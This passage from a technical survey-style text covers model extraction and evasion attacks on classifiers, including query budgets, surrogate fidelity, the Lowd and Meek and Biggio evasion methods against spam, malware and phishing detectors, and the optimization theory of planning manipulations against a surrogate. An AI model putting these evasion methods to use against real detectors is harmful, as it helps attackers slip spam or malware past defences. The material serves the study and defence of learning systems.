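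Real copies show the same difference. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, extracted a target model that classified papers in a citation network with 64.9% accuracy. One of their surrogates was more accurate, at 68.5%, but agreed with the target on only 83% of papers. Only fidelity matters to a planner, who needs to predict the target's scores whether or not they are sensible.

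Perfect fidelity is also harder to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues found that random variation in training, even from the graphics processor alone, prevents two runs from producing identical models. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had all the training data and settings. Jagielski and colleagues avoided this limit by computing the network's parameters directly from its outputs, much as in the logistic case. The resulting copy agreed with the target on all the test samples. They list scaling up this method and reducing the capabilities it requires as open problems.

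### How fidelity grows with the query budget

Recent benchmarks measure how much an attack gains from each additional query. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve extraction attacks on graph neural networks, which classify each item in a graph from its own features and those of the items it links to. They used ten graphs, repeated each run with three random seeds, and set five query budgets, from 0.05 to 1.00 times the size of the test set.

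Most of the gain in accuracy came at small budgets. On a citation network of 2,708 papers, the accuracy of one attack's surrogate rose from 67.4% at the smallest budget to 75.4% at 0.10, 79.7% at 0.25, 80.8% at 0.50 and 81.7% at 1.00. Its fidelity at the full budget was 92.4%. Zhao and colleagues report that fidelity levels off at around half the full budget for the family of six attacks that includes this one. At medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the networks.

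The pattern has exceptions. On a network of computer products, another attack in the same family had 38% fidelity at a query budget of 0.10 and 84% at 1.00. The fidelity of an attack from outside the family fell from 36% at the smallest budget to 23% at the largest. Some of these changes are probably noise, because there were three seeds and the standard deviations often exceed ten points.

A flat curve also doesn't rule out further gains from a different surrogate or a different way of choosing queries. In the benchmark, fidelity depended heavily on the choice of inputs. The attack with 92.4% fidelity on the citation network averaged 84% across seven networks and all budgets when it could build its queries from real features and links, but 20% when it had neither. Attacks designed to generate their own inputs avoided this drop, and the best of them averaged about 90%.

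Xu and colleagues found a similar dependence on the source of the queries. Their target was a graph foundation model, a large model trained on several networks so that it can classify items in new ones. It returned an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item, which is much more informative than a label. The table shows the average fidelity on three unseen networks for one type of surrogate, in percent:

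| Queries | From OGBN-ArXiv | From a mixture | From ArXiv-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.2 | 64.3 | 58.3 |
| 250 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 81.8 | 75.7 | 74.2 |
| 1,000 | 82.9 | 78.3 | 76.6 |

OGBN-ArXiv and ArXiv-2023 are both networks of academic papers, and the mixture adds queries from PubMed, a network of medical papers. Queries from PubMed alone gave 50.9% fidelity with 100 queries and 64.3% with 1,000. A hundred queries from the best source therefore gave higher fidelity than a thousand from PubMed, the worst source, even though PubMed was part of the target's training data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how closely the queries resemble the cases used for evaluation.

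With the best source, going from 100 to 500 queries added 8.7 points, and going from 500 to 1,000 added another 1.1. Removing the query limit and using all the target's training networks brought the average to 86.6%. Xu and colleagues trained for more epochs when they had fewer queries, so the differences are not due only to the number of queries.

### What a fidelity figure can hide

All these figures depend on which inputs the researchers used to test agreement. Suppose a lender's decision tree has a branch that only one applicant in a thousand reaches. A surrogate that gets this branch entirely wrong can still have 99.9% fidelity on ordinary applicants, but a planner who searches it for the easiest route to approval might end up in that branch. Oksuz and colleagues warn in their *SoK* that ordinary test data can miss such branches, and they prefer evaluations that also sample inputs uniformly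 from the whole range of feature values.

Tramèr and colleagues measured both, and their results support the warning. The neural network copy made from 1,112 queries disagreed with its target on 1.8% of test cases but on 5.7% of uniformly sampled inputs. Uniform sampling can also miss errors. One copy of a spam-filtering tree agreed with its target on 100% of uniform inputs, to two decimal places, but on only 87.2% of real test emails. Real emails can be concentrated in a small part of the feature space that random points almost never hit. Neither measure is designed to cover the inputs that a plan would use.

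Results at a single query budget can also mislead, so the survey recommends reporting fidelity as a curve against the number of queries, along with the number needed to reach a fixed level. The ranking of active learning and Lowd and Meek's method reverses as the budget grows, so a test at one budget would give the wrong ranking for the other. In an image-classification experiment that the survey describes, a copy made with gradients reached 91.6% accuracy after 20 million queries, against 81.1% without them. Only the full curve shows that the gradient method had already reached 81.1% after 2.5 million queries, an eighth as many.

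Summaries of curves also need care. Zhao and colleagues compare attacks by the budget at which each reaches 90% of its own best fidelity, so an attack that never gets past 35% fidelity can look very efficient.

### Evading a classifier without copying it

An attacker who wants one email to get past a filter does not need to know how the filter treats every other email. Lowd and Meek made this precise. Their adversary has one example that the classifier $c$ flags and one that it passes, can query any other input, and has a cost $a(x)$ for using input $x$ instead of the ideal one. Writing $c(x)=0$ for an input that passes, the **minimal adversarial cost** is

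$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

A class of classifiers is **ACRE $k$-learnable** (adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds a passing input that costs at most $k$ times this minimum. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the description of the classifier and the two examples. In the loan example, the cheapest route to approval is 2 units of saving, so paying 2.5 units for bills instead costs 1.25 times the minimum. This factor measures the excess cost of a fixed result, whereas the solution gap measures how much worse the result is for a fixed budget.

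For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove $(1+\epsilon)$-learnability when the attacker is minimizing a weighted sum of the feature changes, so the attacker can get as close to the minimum as they like. Their algorithm estimates all the classifier's weights, so this result does not show that evasion needs less information than copying the classifier.

The separation appears when features are either present or absent, like words in an email. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the classification is NP-complete in this case, so no efficient method is known for learning even the signs of all the relevant weights. Yet if every change costs the same, an attacker can efficiently find a passing email with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The algorithm starts from an email known to pass and lists its differences from the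 ideal email as changes. It drops unnecessary changes, replaces two changes with one when the email still passes, and stops when it can do neither. If a passing email with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more to make the email pass than the two least useful changes in the current email combined, so the algorithm could still make a replacement.

They tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In over half the successful runs, the result was within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst was 50% above it. But between 16% and 28% of runs, depending on the filter, failed at the start because the attacker never found a word that changed the outcome. The median number of queries was between 9,000 and 25,000 when the attacker had a list of 1,000 words to change, and above 100,000 when the list had 23,000.

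Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, search directly for a passing input that requires little change, without first estimating the boundary. Their method covers any classifier for which either the flagged or the passing inputs form a convex set. A longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), solves the linear case with fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method. The loan example shows how an attacker can use fewer queries. Once the attacker knows that 2 units of saving are enough, they can try 2 units of each other feature. A single rejection shows that changing that feature alone would take more than 2 units, so the attacker never has to learn its weight.

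Copying the model takes fewer queries than searching the target directly when the attacker has many attacks to plan. Tramèr and colleagues compared the two approaches on a face-recognition model, looking for the image that the model most confidently assigned to a given person. An earlier attack that searched the target directly needed about 20,600 queries per person. Extracting the model took 41,216 queries, after which they could search the copy for all 40 people without querying the target again. Direct search took fewer queries for one person and about the same number for two, but would have taken about 800,000 for all 40.

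## Planning the manipulation against the surrogate

A planner usually has to respect more than the manipulation budget. For the loan applicant, the full problem is

$$\max_x\ \hat f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k\,|x_k - x_{0k}| \le B, \quad x_k \in C_k, \quad \sum_k g_{jk}x_k \le h_j$$

The first constraint is the budget, and each unit of change in feature $k$ uses $c_k$ of it. The second keeps each feature within its feasible range $C_k$. The third applies to each link $j$ between features.

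The network defender in Shi and colleagues faces all three. A machine can delay its replies to a scan by a few seconds, but a much longer delay would look suspicious, so this feature has a range. A Linux machine cannot offer ActiveX, which is a Windows technology, so the two on/off features for Linux and ActiveX may sum to at most one. The objective is different from the applicant's because the defender cares about which machine the attacker picks. If an attack on machine $i$ costs the defender $u_i$, the expected loss is

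$$U(x,\hat f) = \sum_i u_i\,\hat P(i)$$

where $\hat P(i)$ is the machine's share of the total score on the surrogate.

### When a ranked list is enough

When the score and costs are linear, the planner first changes the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, as in the original loan example. If that feature reaches its limit, the planner moves on to the one with the next highest ratio. Suppose saving still has a weight of 0.5 and a cost of 1, while bills have a weight of 0.4, a cost of 0.5 and room to rise by only one unit. The ratios are 0.5 for saving and 0.8 for bills, so an applicant with a budget of 1 first spends 0.5 on bills for a gain of 0.4, then 0.5 on saving for a gain of 0.25. The total gain is 0.65, compared with 0.5 from saving alone.

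The same pattern appears in attacks on malware detectors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2013) modified malicious PDF files to evade detectors that count keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them, so the attack could only increase the counts. Against a linear detector, the method kept adding the keyword whose weight most helped evasion until its count reached the upper limit, then moved to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection.

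The ranking can fail if changes are all-or-nothing. Suppose the applicant can increase saving only by a full unit. After paying for bills, they have half a unit of budget left, which is too little to increase saving, so their gain is 0.4. Saving alone would have given 0.5. The applicant loses 20% of the possible gain despite knowing both weights exactly.

### Why a perfect surrogate does not make planning easy

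This is a small case of the knapsack problem, which is to pick the items with the most total value without exceeding a weight limit. Shi and colleagues prove that the defender's planning problem is NP-hard by turning any knapsack problem into a network.

Each item becomes a machine with a single on/off feature. The machine's score is 1 when the feature is off and 2 when it is on, and switching it on costs the item's weight. An item of value $v_i$ gives its machine a loss of $(1-v_i)/\delta$. One extra machine has a loss of $(1+V+\sum_i v_i)/\delta$, where $V$ is the total value wanted and $\delta$ is a constant large enough to keep all losses at 1 or below. The defender asks whether the expected loss can be as low as $1/\delta$. Multiplying through by the total score reduces this to

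$$\sum_i v_i y_i \ge V$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the defender switches machine $i$ on and 0 otherwise. This is exactly the knapsack question. A defender with a fast method for every network could therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing that. The proof gives the defender the true scoring function, so better data would not remove the difficulty.

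However, NP-hardness is a worst-case property, and knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems. Standard methods solve it quickly when the costs are small whole numbers.

Planning is also easy if the defender has no budget limit and can set every feature freely. Raising a machine's score lowers the expected loss exactly when that machine's own loss is below the score-weighted average of the others. Each machine should therefore have either the highest possible score or the lowest, with the high scores going to the least harmful machines. The defender sorts the machines by loss and tries every cut-off. For four machines with losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and scores that can be anywhere from 1 to 5, the results are:

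| Machines raised to a score of 5 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.575 |
| The least harmful one | 0.338 |
| The two least harmful | 0.392 |
| The three least harmful | 0.494 |

The best cut-off depends on how large the scores are. If the highest possible score were 1.1, raising two machines would be slightly better than raising one.

### Two integer programs

For the general problem with a budget, Shi and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers split the problem into cases and discard those that cannot beat the best solution found so far, which lets them bound how far their answer is from the optimum. The defender's problem has two nonlinear parts, the score $\exp(w\cdot x)$ and the division by the total score.

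Because only relative scores matter, the exponent can be shifted to lie between $-2W$ and 0, where $W$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The defender cuts this range into segments of length $\epsilon$ and, on each segment, replaces the exponential curve with a straight line joining its ends. On/off variables force the program to fill the segments in order. With $\epsilon$ below 1, the line overstates a score by a factor of at most $1+\epsilon^2/2$, which changes the expected loss of any plan by at most $\epsilon^2$. This error can affect both the chosen plan and the best plan, so the chosen plan is at most $2\epsilon^2$ worse than the best.

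With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.005, for losses that range from −1 to 1. The bound is conservative because the line is at most about $\epsilon^2/8$ above the curve, in relative terms. Halving $\epsilon$ cuts the bound to a quarter of its size but doubles the number of segments for every machine.

The first version of the program removes the division by rescaling all the variables, which adds many new variables and constraints. The second version uses binary search instead. The defender guesses a loss $\delta$ and minimizes

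$$\sum_i f_i\,(u_i - \delta)$$

where $f_i$ is the approximated score of machine $i$. If the minimum is negative, some plan has an expected loss below $\delta$, and if it is positive, none does. In the four-machine example, a guess of 0.4 gives −0.5 and a guess of 0.3 gives +0.3, so the best loss is between them. Each guess halves the interval. Going from an interval of −1 to 1 down to a tolerance of 0.0001 takes 15 rounds, and the final plan is at most $2\epsilon^2$ plus the tolerance worse than the best.

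Solving a series of smaller programs was much faster than solving one large one. In tests where the defender knew the attacker's scoring function, the binary-search version handled networks of 200 machines, while the first version did not get beyond 20. The two versions produced plans of nearly equal quality.

### Planning against a neural network

The straight-line approximation works because the exponent is a weighted sum of the features. When the attacker's scoring function is a neural network, Shi and colleagues use three methods that don't have the same guarantee.

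Gradient descent here adjusts the features, instead of a model's parameters, to reduce the expected loss. Ipopt, a general solver for non-convex problems, also uses derivatives but handles the constraints more elaborately. Both can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even if a very different plan would be better.

The greedy rule adapts the method used when there is no budget. It uses gradients to find the feature settings with the highest and lowest scores. It then gives the high-scoring settings to the least harmful machines and the low-scoring ones to the most harmful, working inwards from both ends of the list until the budget runs out or the two ends meet. With a large enough budget, it always splits the list in the middle. In the four-machine example, it would raise the scores of two machines when raising one is best, giving a loss 16% above the minimum. It also never considers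 a partial change to a machine that would use less of the budget.

With 12 features per machine, gradient descent found better plans than Ipopt or the greedy rule, and Ipopt was the slowest on most problems. The researchers had no exact answer for the network, so they measured each method's gap against gradient descent's plan. Gradient descent's gap is therefore zero by definition, and the comparison does not show how good its plans are. A separate test with the simpler exponential score suggests that they are decent, because gradient descent came close to the integer program's answer, though it did worse as the number of machines grew.

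### Images and records

Attacks on classifiers have the same form. Biggio and colleagues minimize the surrogate's score for "malicious" subject to a maximum distance from the original file. For images, the usual limit is a small distance, so that the picture still looks the same to a person. A standard method is projected gradient descent. If $\hat f$ is the score that the attacker wants to raise, one common version takes steps of

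$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + s\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla \hat f(x^t)\right)$$

Every feature moves by the step size $s$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and $\Pi$ brings the result back within the limit. For a linear score, the signs are enough to plan the attack if each feature has its own limit, because the best plan pushes every feature to its limit in the direction that helps the attacker. With a shared budget, the attacker would have to choose between features, so they would also need to know which ones change the score most per unit of budget.

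Records in a table need further constraints, because many combinations of values are impossible in reality. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, distinguish four kinds: features that the attacker cannot change, upper and lower bounds, types such as whole numbers or categories, and relations between features. In their credit-scoring data, the lender controls 19 of the features, and there are ten relations between features. Their gradient method, CAPGD, subtracts a penalty for each violated constraint from the quantity it maximizes. After every step, it also recalculates any feature that other features determine.

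*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) adapts the gradient steps to the types of the features. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole numbers and switches categories as a unit. A solver then adjusts as few features as possible so that the record satisfies relations mined from the data. On a phishing data set, ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the model while satisfying the constraints in 3.3% of cases. Adding the solver raised this to 67.1%, and the full method reached 87.6%.

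A planner can also get the constraints wrong. When Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to edit 11 real phishing pages according to their plans, they succeeded on at most about 55% of the pages. The mined relations had missed subtle dependencies, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page. In this test, using the relations worked no better than changing fewer features. A better surrogate or a better search would not prevent such failures, because they come from a wrong list of allowed plans.

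Many studies leave out some of these constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found 28 studies that enforce relations between features and 13 that also handle unchangeable features and structural limits. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still leaves enforcing such constraints to future evaluations. *TabularBench* (2024) warns that ignoring them makes models look more robust than they are. One reason is that an impossible record counts as a failed attack, even if planning with the constraints could have produced a possible one.

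### How much the search alone can lose

Researchers can isolate planning error by giving the planner the true model, so that any shortfall comes from the search. Simonetto and colleagues did this with several attacks under the same limit on changes. Before the attacks, one of their credit-scoring networks correctly classified 68.3% of the loans they targeted. An older gradient method for constrained data left this figure unchanged, and CAPGD cut it to 0.2%.

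CAPGD had no effect on any of five networks that detect botnet traffic, where the data have 360 constraints. Genetic search did better on some of them. It keeps a population of candidate records and judges them on how well they fool the model, stay close to the original and satisfy the constraints (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*). It reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%. With ten times as many rounds, the second network's accuracy also fell to zero. Two other networks stayed at 95.3% throughout. Either no allowed change fools them, or none of the methods found one.

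An exact planner could settle the question, and one exists for some networks. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. The input space of such a network divides into regions where the network is linear, so an integer program with one on/off variable per unit can represent it exactly. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that these programs can take too long to solve, and compare faster methods that search locally. They tested networks of 36 sizes, with up to 1,000 inputs and eight hidden layers, and gave each run two hours. A method that solves a linear program in every region it visits did best on the shallowest, narrowest networks. Gradient steps, which need little computation, did better with random restarts as the networks grew. However, the networks had random weights. The study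 also measured each method against the best result that any of them found, so the distance to the true maximum is unknown.

Biggio and colleagues show how a search can fail even when the attacker fully knows the model. Neural networks resisted their attack better than other detectors, apparently because the score is almost flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, many more files evaded detection. The success rate fell only slightly when the attack used a surrogate fitted to 100 samples instead of the real model. For the neural networks, poor search seems to have limited the attack more than the small data set did.

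For the network defender, the two kinds of loss can be written separately. Let $\hat x$ be the plan that the search finds, $\tilde x$ the best plan on the surrogate and $x^*$ the best plan on the true scoring function:

$$U(\hat x,f)-U(x^*,f) = \underbrace{U(\hat x,\hat f)-U(\tilde x,\hat f)}_{\text{planning error}} + \underbrace{\big[U(\hat x,f)-U(\hat x,\hat f)\big]+\big[U(\tilde x,\hat f)-U(x^*,f)\big]}_{\text{due to imperfect learning}}$$

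The planning error depends only on the surrogate, so the defender can bound it without more data, for example with the integer program. The remaining error is zero if the surrogate is perfect. Shi and colleagues prove that this remaining error is at most eight times the relative error in the learned scores, provided that the relative error is no more than a quarter. Reducing the planning error does not always reduce the total error, because a more thorough search can also find manipulations that the surrogate scores incorrectly.

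### What each planner needs from the surrogate

| Planner | What the surrogate must get right |
|---|---|
| Ranked list | the order of the weight-to-cost ratios, and which direction helps |
| Integer programs | the relative scores of all allowed feature settings |
| Gradient descent, Ipopt | the gradients along the path of the search |
| Projected steps by sign | the signs of those gradients |
| Greedy rule | which settings give the highest and lowest scores |
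| Genetic search | the ranking of the candidate plans it compares |

These conditions are sufficient, but a planner may find a good plan without them. An integer program, for instance, can still find the best plan with wrong scores, as long as that plan ranks first.

A surrogate can predict scores accurately and still have inaccurate gradients. Suppose the true gain from saving is $0.5x$, the applicant can raise $x$ from 0 to 1, and the surrogate is $0.5x + 0.01\sin(100x)$. The surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.01, so a plan that maximizes it exactly loses at most 0.02 of the true gain. But its slope varies between −0.5 and 1.5. Gradient ascent from $x = 0$ with very small steps stops at the first local maximum, near $x = 0.02$, and gets only about 2% of the available gain.

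## How errors in the surrogate become worse plans

In the last example, the surrogate was never wrong by more than 0.01, and its best plan could lose at most 0.02. The same factor of two holds in general. If $|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\le\epsilon$ for every allowed plan $x$, then

$$f(\hat x)\ \ge\ \hat f(\hat x)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \hat f(x^*)-\epsilon\ \ge\ f(x^*)-2\epsilon$$

The outer steps use the surrogate's accuracy at $\hat x$ and $x^*$. The middle step holds because $\hat x$ has the highest score on the surrogate. If the search stops $\eta$ short of that score, the loss is at most $2\epsilon+\eta$.

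Writing $e(x)=\hat f(x)-f(x)$ for the surrogate's error shows more exactly where the loss comes from:

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\ \le\ e(\hat x)-e(x^*)$$

Only the difference between the surrogate's error on the chosen plan and its error on the best plan matters. If the surrogate overrates every plan by the same amount, the planner loses nothing. The planner loses the most when the surrogate overrates the chosen plan and underrates the best one.

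In the loan example, suppose each estimated weight is within 0.05 of the true one. The bound then allows a loss of 0.1. This loss can occur if the surrogate puts both saving and bills at 0.45, because the applicant may then pick bills and gain 0.4 instead of 0.5. If both errors are even slightly below 0.05, the weights stay in the right order and the loss drops to zero, although the bound, which shrinks smoothly with the error, is still close to 0.1.

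An applicant who only has to pass a threshold can use $\epsilon$ as a safety margin. Any plan that beats the threshold by $\epsilon$ on the surrogate also passes on the true score, though it takes some extra effort. Without this margin, some applicants fall just short. They belong to what researchers in strategic classification call the enlargement set, the people whose outcome changes because they respond to an estimate of the rule.

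### The bound for choices among items

For the network defender, the corresponding result is Theorem 6 of Shi and colleagues, the eightfold bound from the last section. If every learned score is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the true one, with $\epsilon\le 1/4$, and the plan is within $\eta$ of the best on the surrogate, then

$$U(\hat x,f)-U(x^*,f)\ \le\ 8\epsilon+\eta$$

The proof adapts an argument by Haghtalab and colleagues. A machine's score and the total score can each be off by up to a factor of $1+\epsilon$, so the logarithm of the machine's attack probability is off by at most $2\epsilon$. The relative error in the probability itself is then at most $4\epsilon$. Since every machine's loss is between −1 and 1, the surrogate's estimate of any plan's expected loss is off by at most $4\epsilon$. Doubling this, as before, gives $8\epsilon$.

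With $\epsilon=0.05$, the theorem allows a loss of 0.4 on top of the planning error. In the credit-bureau network, the computed plan lowered the expected loss by only 0.235, so a guarantee of 0.4 would not rule out a plan that is worse than doing nothing.

Most of this looseness comes from the proof. It treats the errors in the probabilities as if they could all do harm at once, but probabilities sum to one, so the surrogate can overrate some machines only by underrating others. In the worst case, it overrates machines that together attract about half the attacks and underrates the rest. This moves a share $\epsilon/(2+\epsilon)$ of the probability, or 2.4% when $\epsilon=0.05$. Moving that share between losses of −1 and 1 changes the expected loss by twice as much, and the bound becomes

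$$\frac{4\epsilon}{2+\epsilon}+\eta$$

This is about 0.098 plus the planning error, a quarter of the original figure. In the credit-bureau network, the losses range only from 0.1 to 0.8, which reduces it further to 0.034, or about 15% of the improvement.

The factor of four matters when a defender uses Theorem 6 to decide how much data to collect. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.02 from imperfect learning, the defender needs $\epsilon=0.0025$ under Theorem 6, but about 0.01 under the direct bound. The required data grow with $1/\epsilon^2$, so the defender needs about 16 times as many observations under Theorem 6's looser bound.

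### What sampling error costs in the loan example

These bounds describe the worst errors of a given size. Errors from a limited sample are random, so the planner will often choose correctly even with a poor surrogate. Suppose that $n$ observations leave each of the applicant's two weights with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The estimated difference between the weights is then 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. The applicant picks the wrong feature when the estimate is negative, which has probability

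$$\Phi\left(-0.1\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each wrong pick costs 20% of the possible gain, so the expected gap is 20% of this probability.

| $n$ | Typical error in each weight | Chance of the wrong feature | Expected gap | Gain promised by the surrogate | Gain delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 36% | 7.2% | 0.570 | 0.464 |
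| 100 | 0.1 | 24% | 4.8% | 0.520 | 0.476 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 8% | 1.6% | 0.503 | 0.492 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The error halves from each row to the next, while the gap falls first to two thirds of its value, then to one third, and then to less than a thirtieth. With 25 observations, the error in the difference between the weights is nearly three times the difference itself, and the applicant does only a little better than tossing a coin, which has an expected gap of 10%. Once the error is well below 0.1, only an unusually large error leads to a wrong choice, and the chance of such an error drops very quickly.

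An applicant who went from 25 to 100 observations might conclude that more data barely help. An applicant with 1,600 would gain almost nothing from more, even though the weights would still be off by 0.025.

The loss also depends on how far apart the options are. With 25 observations and weights that differ by 0.01, the applicant picks wrongly almost half the time but loses only 0.005 on average. If the weights differ by 1, a wrong pick loses far more but almost never happens. The expected loss is greatest, at about 0.048, when the weights differ by about 0.21. With $n$ observations, this maximum is about $0.24/\sqrt n$, so it halves when the error halves, as the $2\epsilon$ bound suggests. For any fixed difference, the expected loss eventually falls much faster as $n$ grows.

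Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove a general version of this for decisions with a linear objective whose coefficients must be predicted, such as choosing a delivery route from forecasts of travel times. In their basic bound, the expected loss is at most $2B$ times the average error in the coefficients, where $B$ limits the size of the decision. The error typically falls like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ observations, so the bound on the loss does too.

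Hu and colleagues then ask how often two decisions are nearly tied. If the chance that the best decision beats the next best by less than $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\delta^\alpha$, the loss falls like $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ for common types of surrogate. For example, $\alpha=1$ when many applicants use the same surrogate and the difference between their two options varies smoothly from one applicant to another. Halving the surrogate's error then halves both the number of applicants it misleads and the amount each of them loses, so the average loss falls to a quarter. In their simulation of a simple problem of this kind, the loss fell almost exactly like $1/n$. The single applicant in the table has a fixed difference of 0.1 and is never near a tie, which corresponds to an arbitrarily large $\alpha$.

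### The optimizer's curse

With 25 observations, the surrogate predicts an average gain of 0.57 for the applicant. The plan actually yields 0.46, and even the best possible plan would yield only 0.50. Each estimated weight is unbiased on its own, but choosing the larger of the two biases the prediction upward, because an estimate is more likely to be the larger one when its error is positive.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it arises whenever someone takes unbiased but uncertain estimates at face value and picks the best. They simulated a choice among three alternatives with equally spaced true values. A simulation error led them to understate the disappointment, so the figures below come from their 2007 correction. The unit is the standard deviation of an estimate.

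| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A plan may fall well short of its predicted score and still be close to the best, so disappointment is different from the loss that the solution gap measures. Disappointment is greatest when the three alternatives are equally good, even though no other choice would have been better. In the loan example with 25 observations, the applicant gets 0.106 less than the surrogate predicted but only 0.036 less than the best plan would have given.

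The curse gets worse with more options. With 30 equally good alternatives and independent errors, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations of the error. A linear surrogate with two weights has only two errors for the search to exploit, but a neural network can have different errors in many regions of the input space. A more extensive search compares more of these regions, which is one reason for over-optimization.

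Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves it further if the estimate is less certain. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and have the same prior, the correction makes the promised gain more realistic but leaves the plan unchanged, because the estimates stay in the same order. The plan can change when some estimates are more certain than others. Suppose the applicant expects weights of around 0.45, give or take 0.1. The estimate from the data is 0.6 for saving, with a standard error of 0.2, and 0.55 for bills, with a standard error of 0.05. The corrected estimates are 0.48 and 0.53, so the applicant should now choose bills.

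A planner who only wants to know what a chosen plan is worth can also set aside some data before fitting the surrogate. An estimate from those data does not have this bias, because the planner did not use them to choose the plan.

### Why good average accuracy is not enough

The $2\epsilon$ bound requires the surrogate to be accurate for every allowed plan, whereas learning error is an average over test inputs. Suppose a planner can choose among 1,000 plans, of which one gains 0.5 and the others gain 0.4. The surrogate is exact except that it predicts a gain of 0.6 for one of the 0.4 plans. Its average error is only 0.0002, but the planner picks that plan because its predicted gain is the highest, and gets 20% less than the best plan would gain.

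The loss is the same if the surrogate rates the best plan at 0.3 and gets everything else right, but the planner is less likely to notice the error. A planner who tries an overrated plan sees a gain of 0.4 instead of the expected 0.6 and can correct the surrogate. If the surrogate underrates the best plan, the planner picks an ordinary one and gets the expected 0.4, with no sign that a better plan exists.

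The bound of Hu and colleagues uses an average over cases, such as different days of traffic. Within each case the objective is linear, so accurate coefficients give an accurate score for every possible decision. When the score is nonlinear, a surrogate that is accurate on one group of plans may be inaccurate on another.

The standard theory of learning has the same limitation. A class of functions is PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct) if a reasonable amount of data is very likely to give a surrogate that is accurate on most new inputs from the same source as the training data, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy on all inputs. Haghtalab and colleagues could guarantee accuracy for all strategies using data from just three, but they had to assume a particular form for the attacker's preferences.

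Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, analyse planners who have a fixed data set and cannot make queries. They measure how often a surrogate ranks a near-optimal plan below a clearly worse one. If the true values of the two plans differ by at least $\gamma$, this requires an error of at least $\gamma/2$ on one of them. It follows that the chance of misranking a random pair is at most

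$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(R_{\text{near}}+R_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{near}}$ is the mean squared error among the near-optimal plans and $R_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean squared error among the others. The two groups count equally here, however few near-optimal plans there are. If they make up 1% of the test inputs, they also have only 1% of the weight in the overall mean squared error, so a surrogate can be very wrong about them and still look accurate.

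Lyu and colleagues also bound the misranking rate for surrogates trained to rank pairs of plans. One term in the bound measures sampling error and shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ with $m$ observations. Another measures the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter for finding the optimum. More data of the same kind leaves this mismatch unchanged.

### When no amount of ordinary data is enough

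*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves that no learning method can overcome this mismatch for some functions, even though they are easy to learn on average and easy to optimize once known.

Their planner chooses up to $k$ of $n$ elements to maximize a coverage function. Each element covers certain items, and the value of a set is the total weight of the items that at least one of its elements covers. For example, a web page's author might choose keywords, each of which brings the page up in certain searches. The planner sees sampled sets with their values, and the number of samples may grow only polynomially with $n$ (no faster than some fixed power of $n$).

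Two sets of keywords can look identical in small samples and still differ in value when used together. Suppose a page can cover one of two topics, with four possible keywords for each:

| Keywords used | Searches reached, topic A | Searches reached, topic B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |

Topics A and B each have four keywords. On topic A, each pair of keywords shares one search that no other keyword reaches. On topic B, all four keywords share one search, and each also reaches two searches that no other keyword does. If no past page used more than two keywords, the author can't tell from those pages which topic is better and has to guess. A wrong guess loses a third of the possible searches.

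Balkanski and colleagues build a much larger version. They pick a small share of the elements at random and divide it into $r$ groups of $k$. One group is good, so its value keeps growing as the planner adds more of its elements, and the others are bad, so their value levels off. All the other elements, the large majority, are masking elements, which cover the same items as the groups do. The proof then has three parts:

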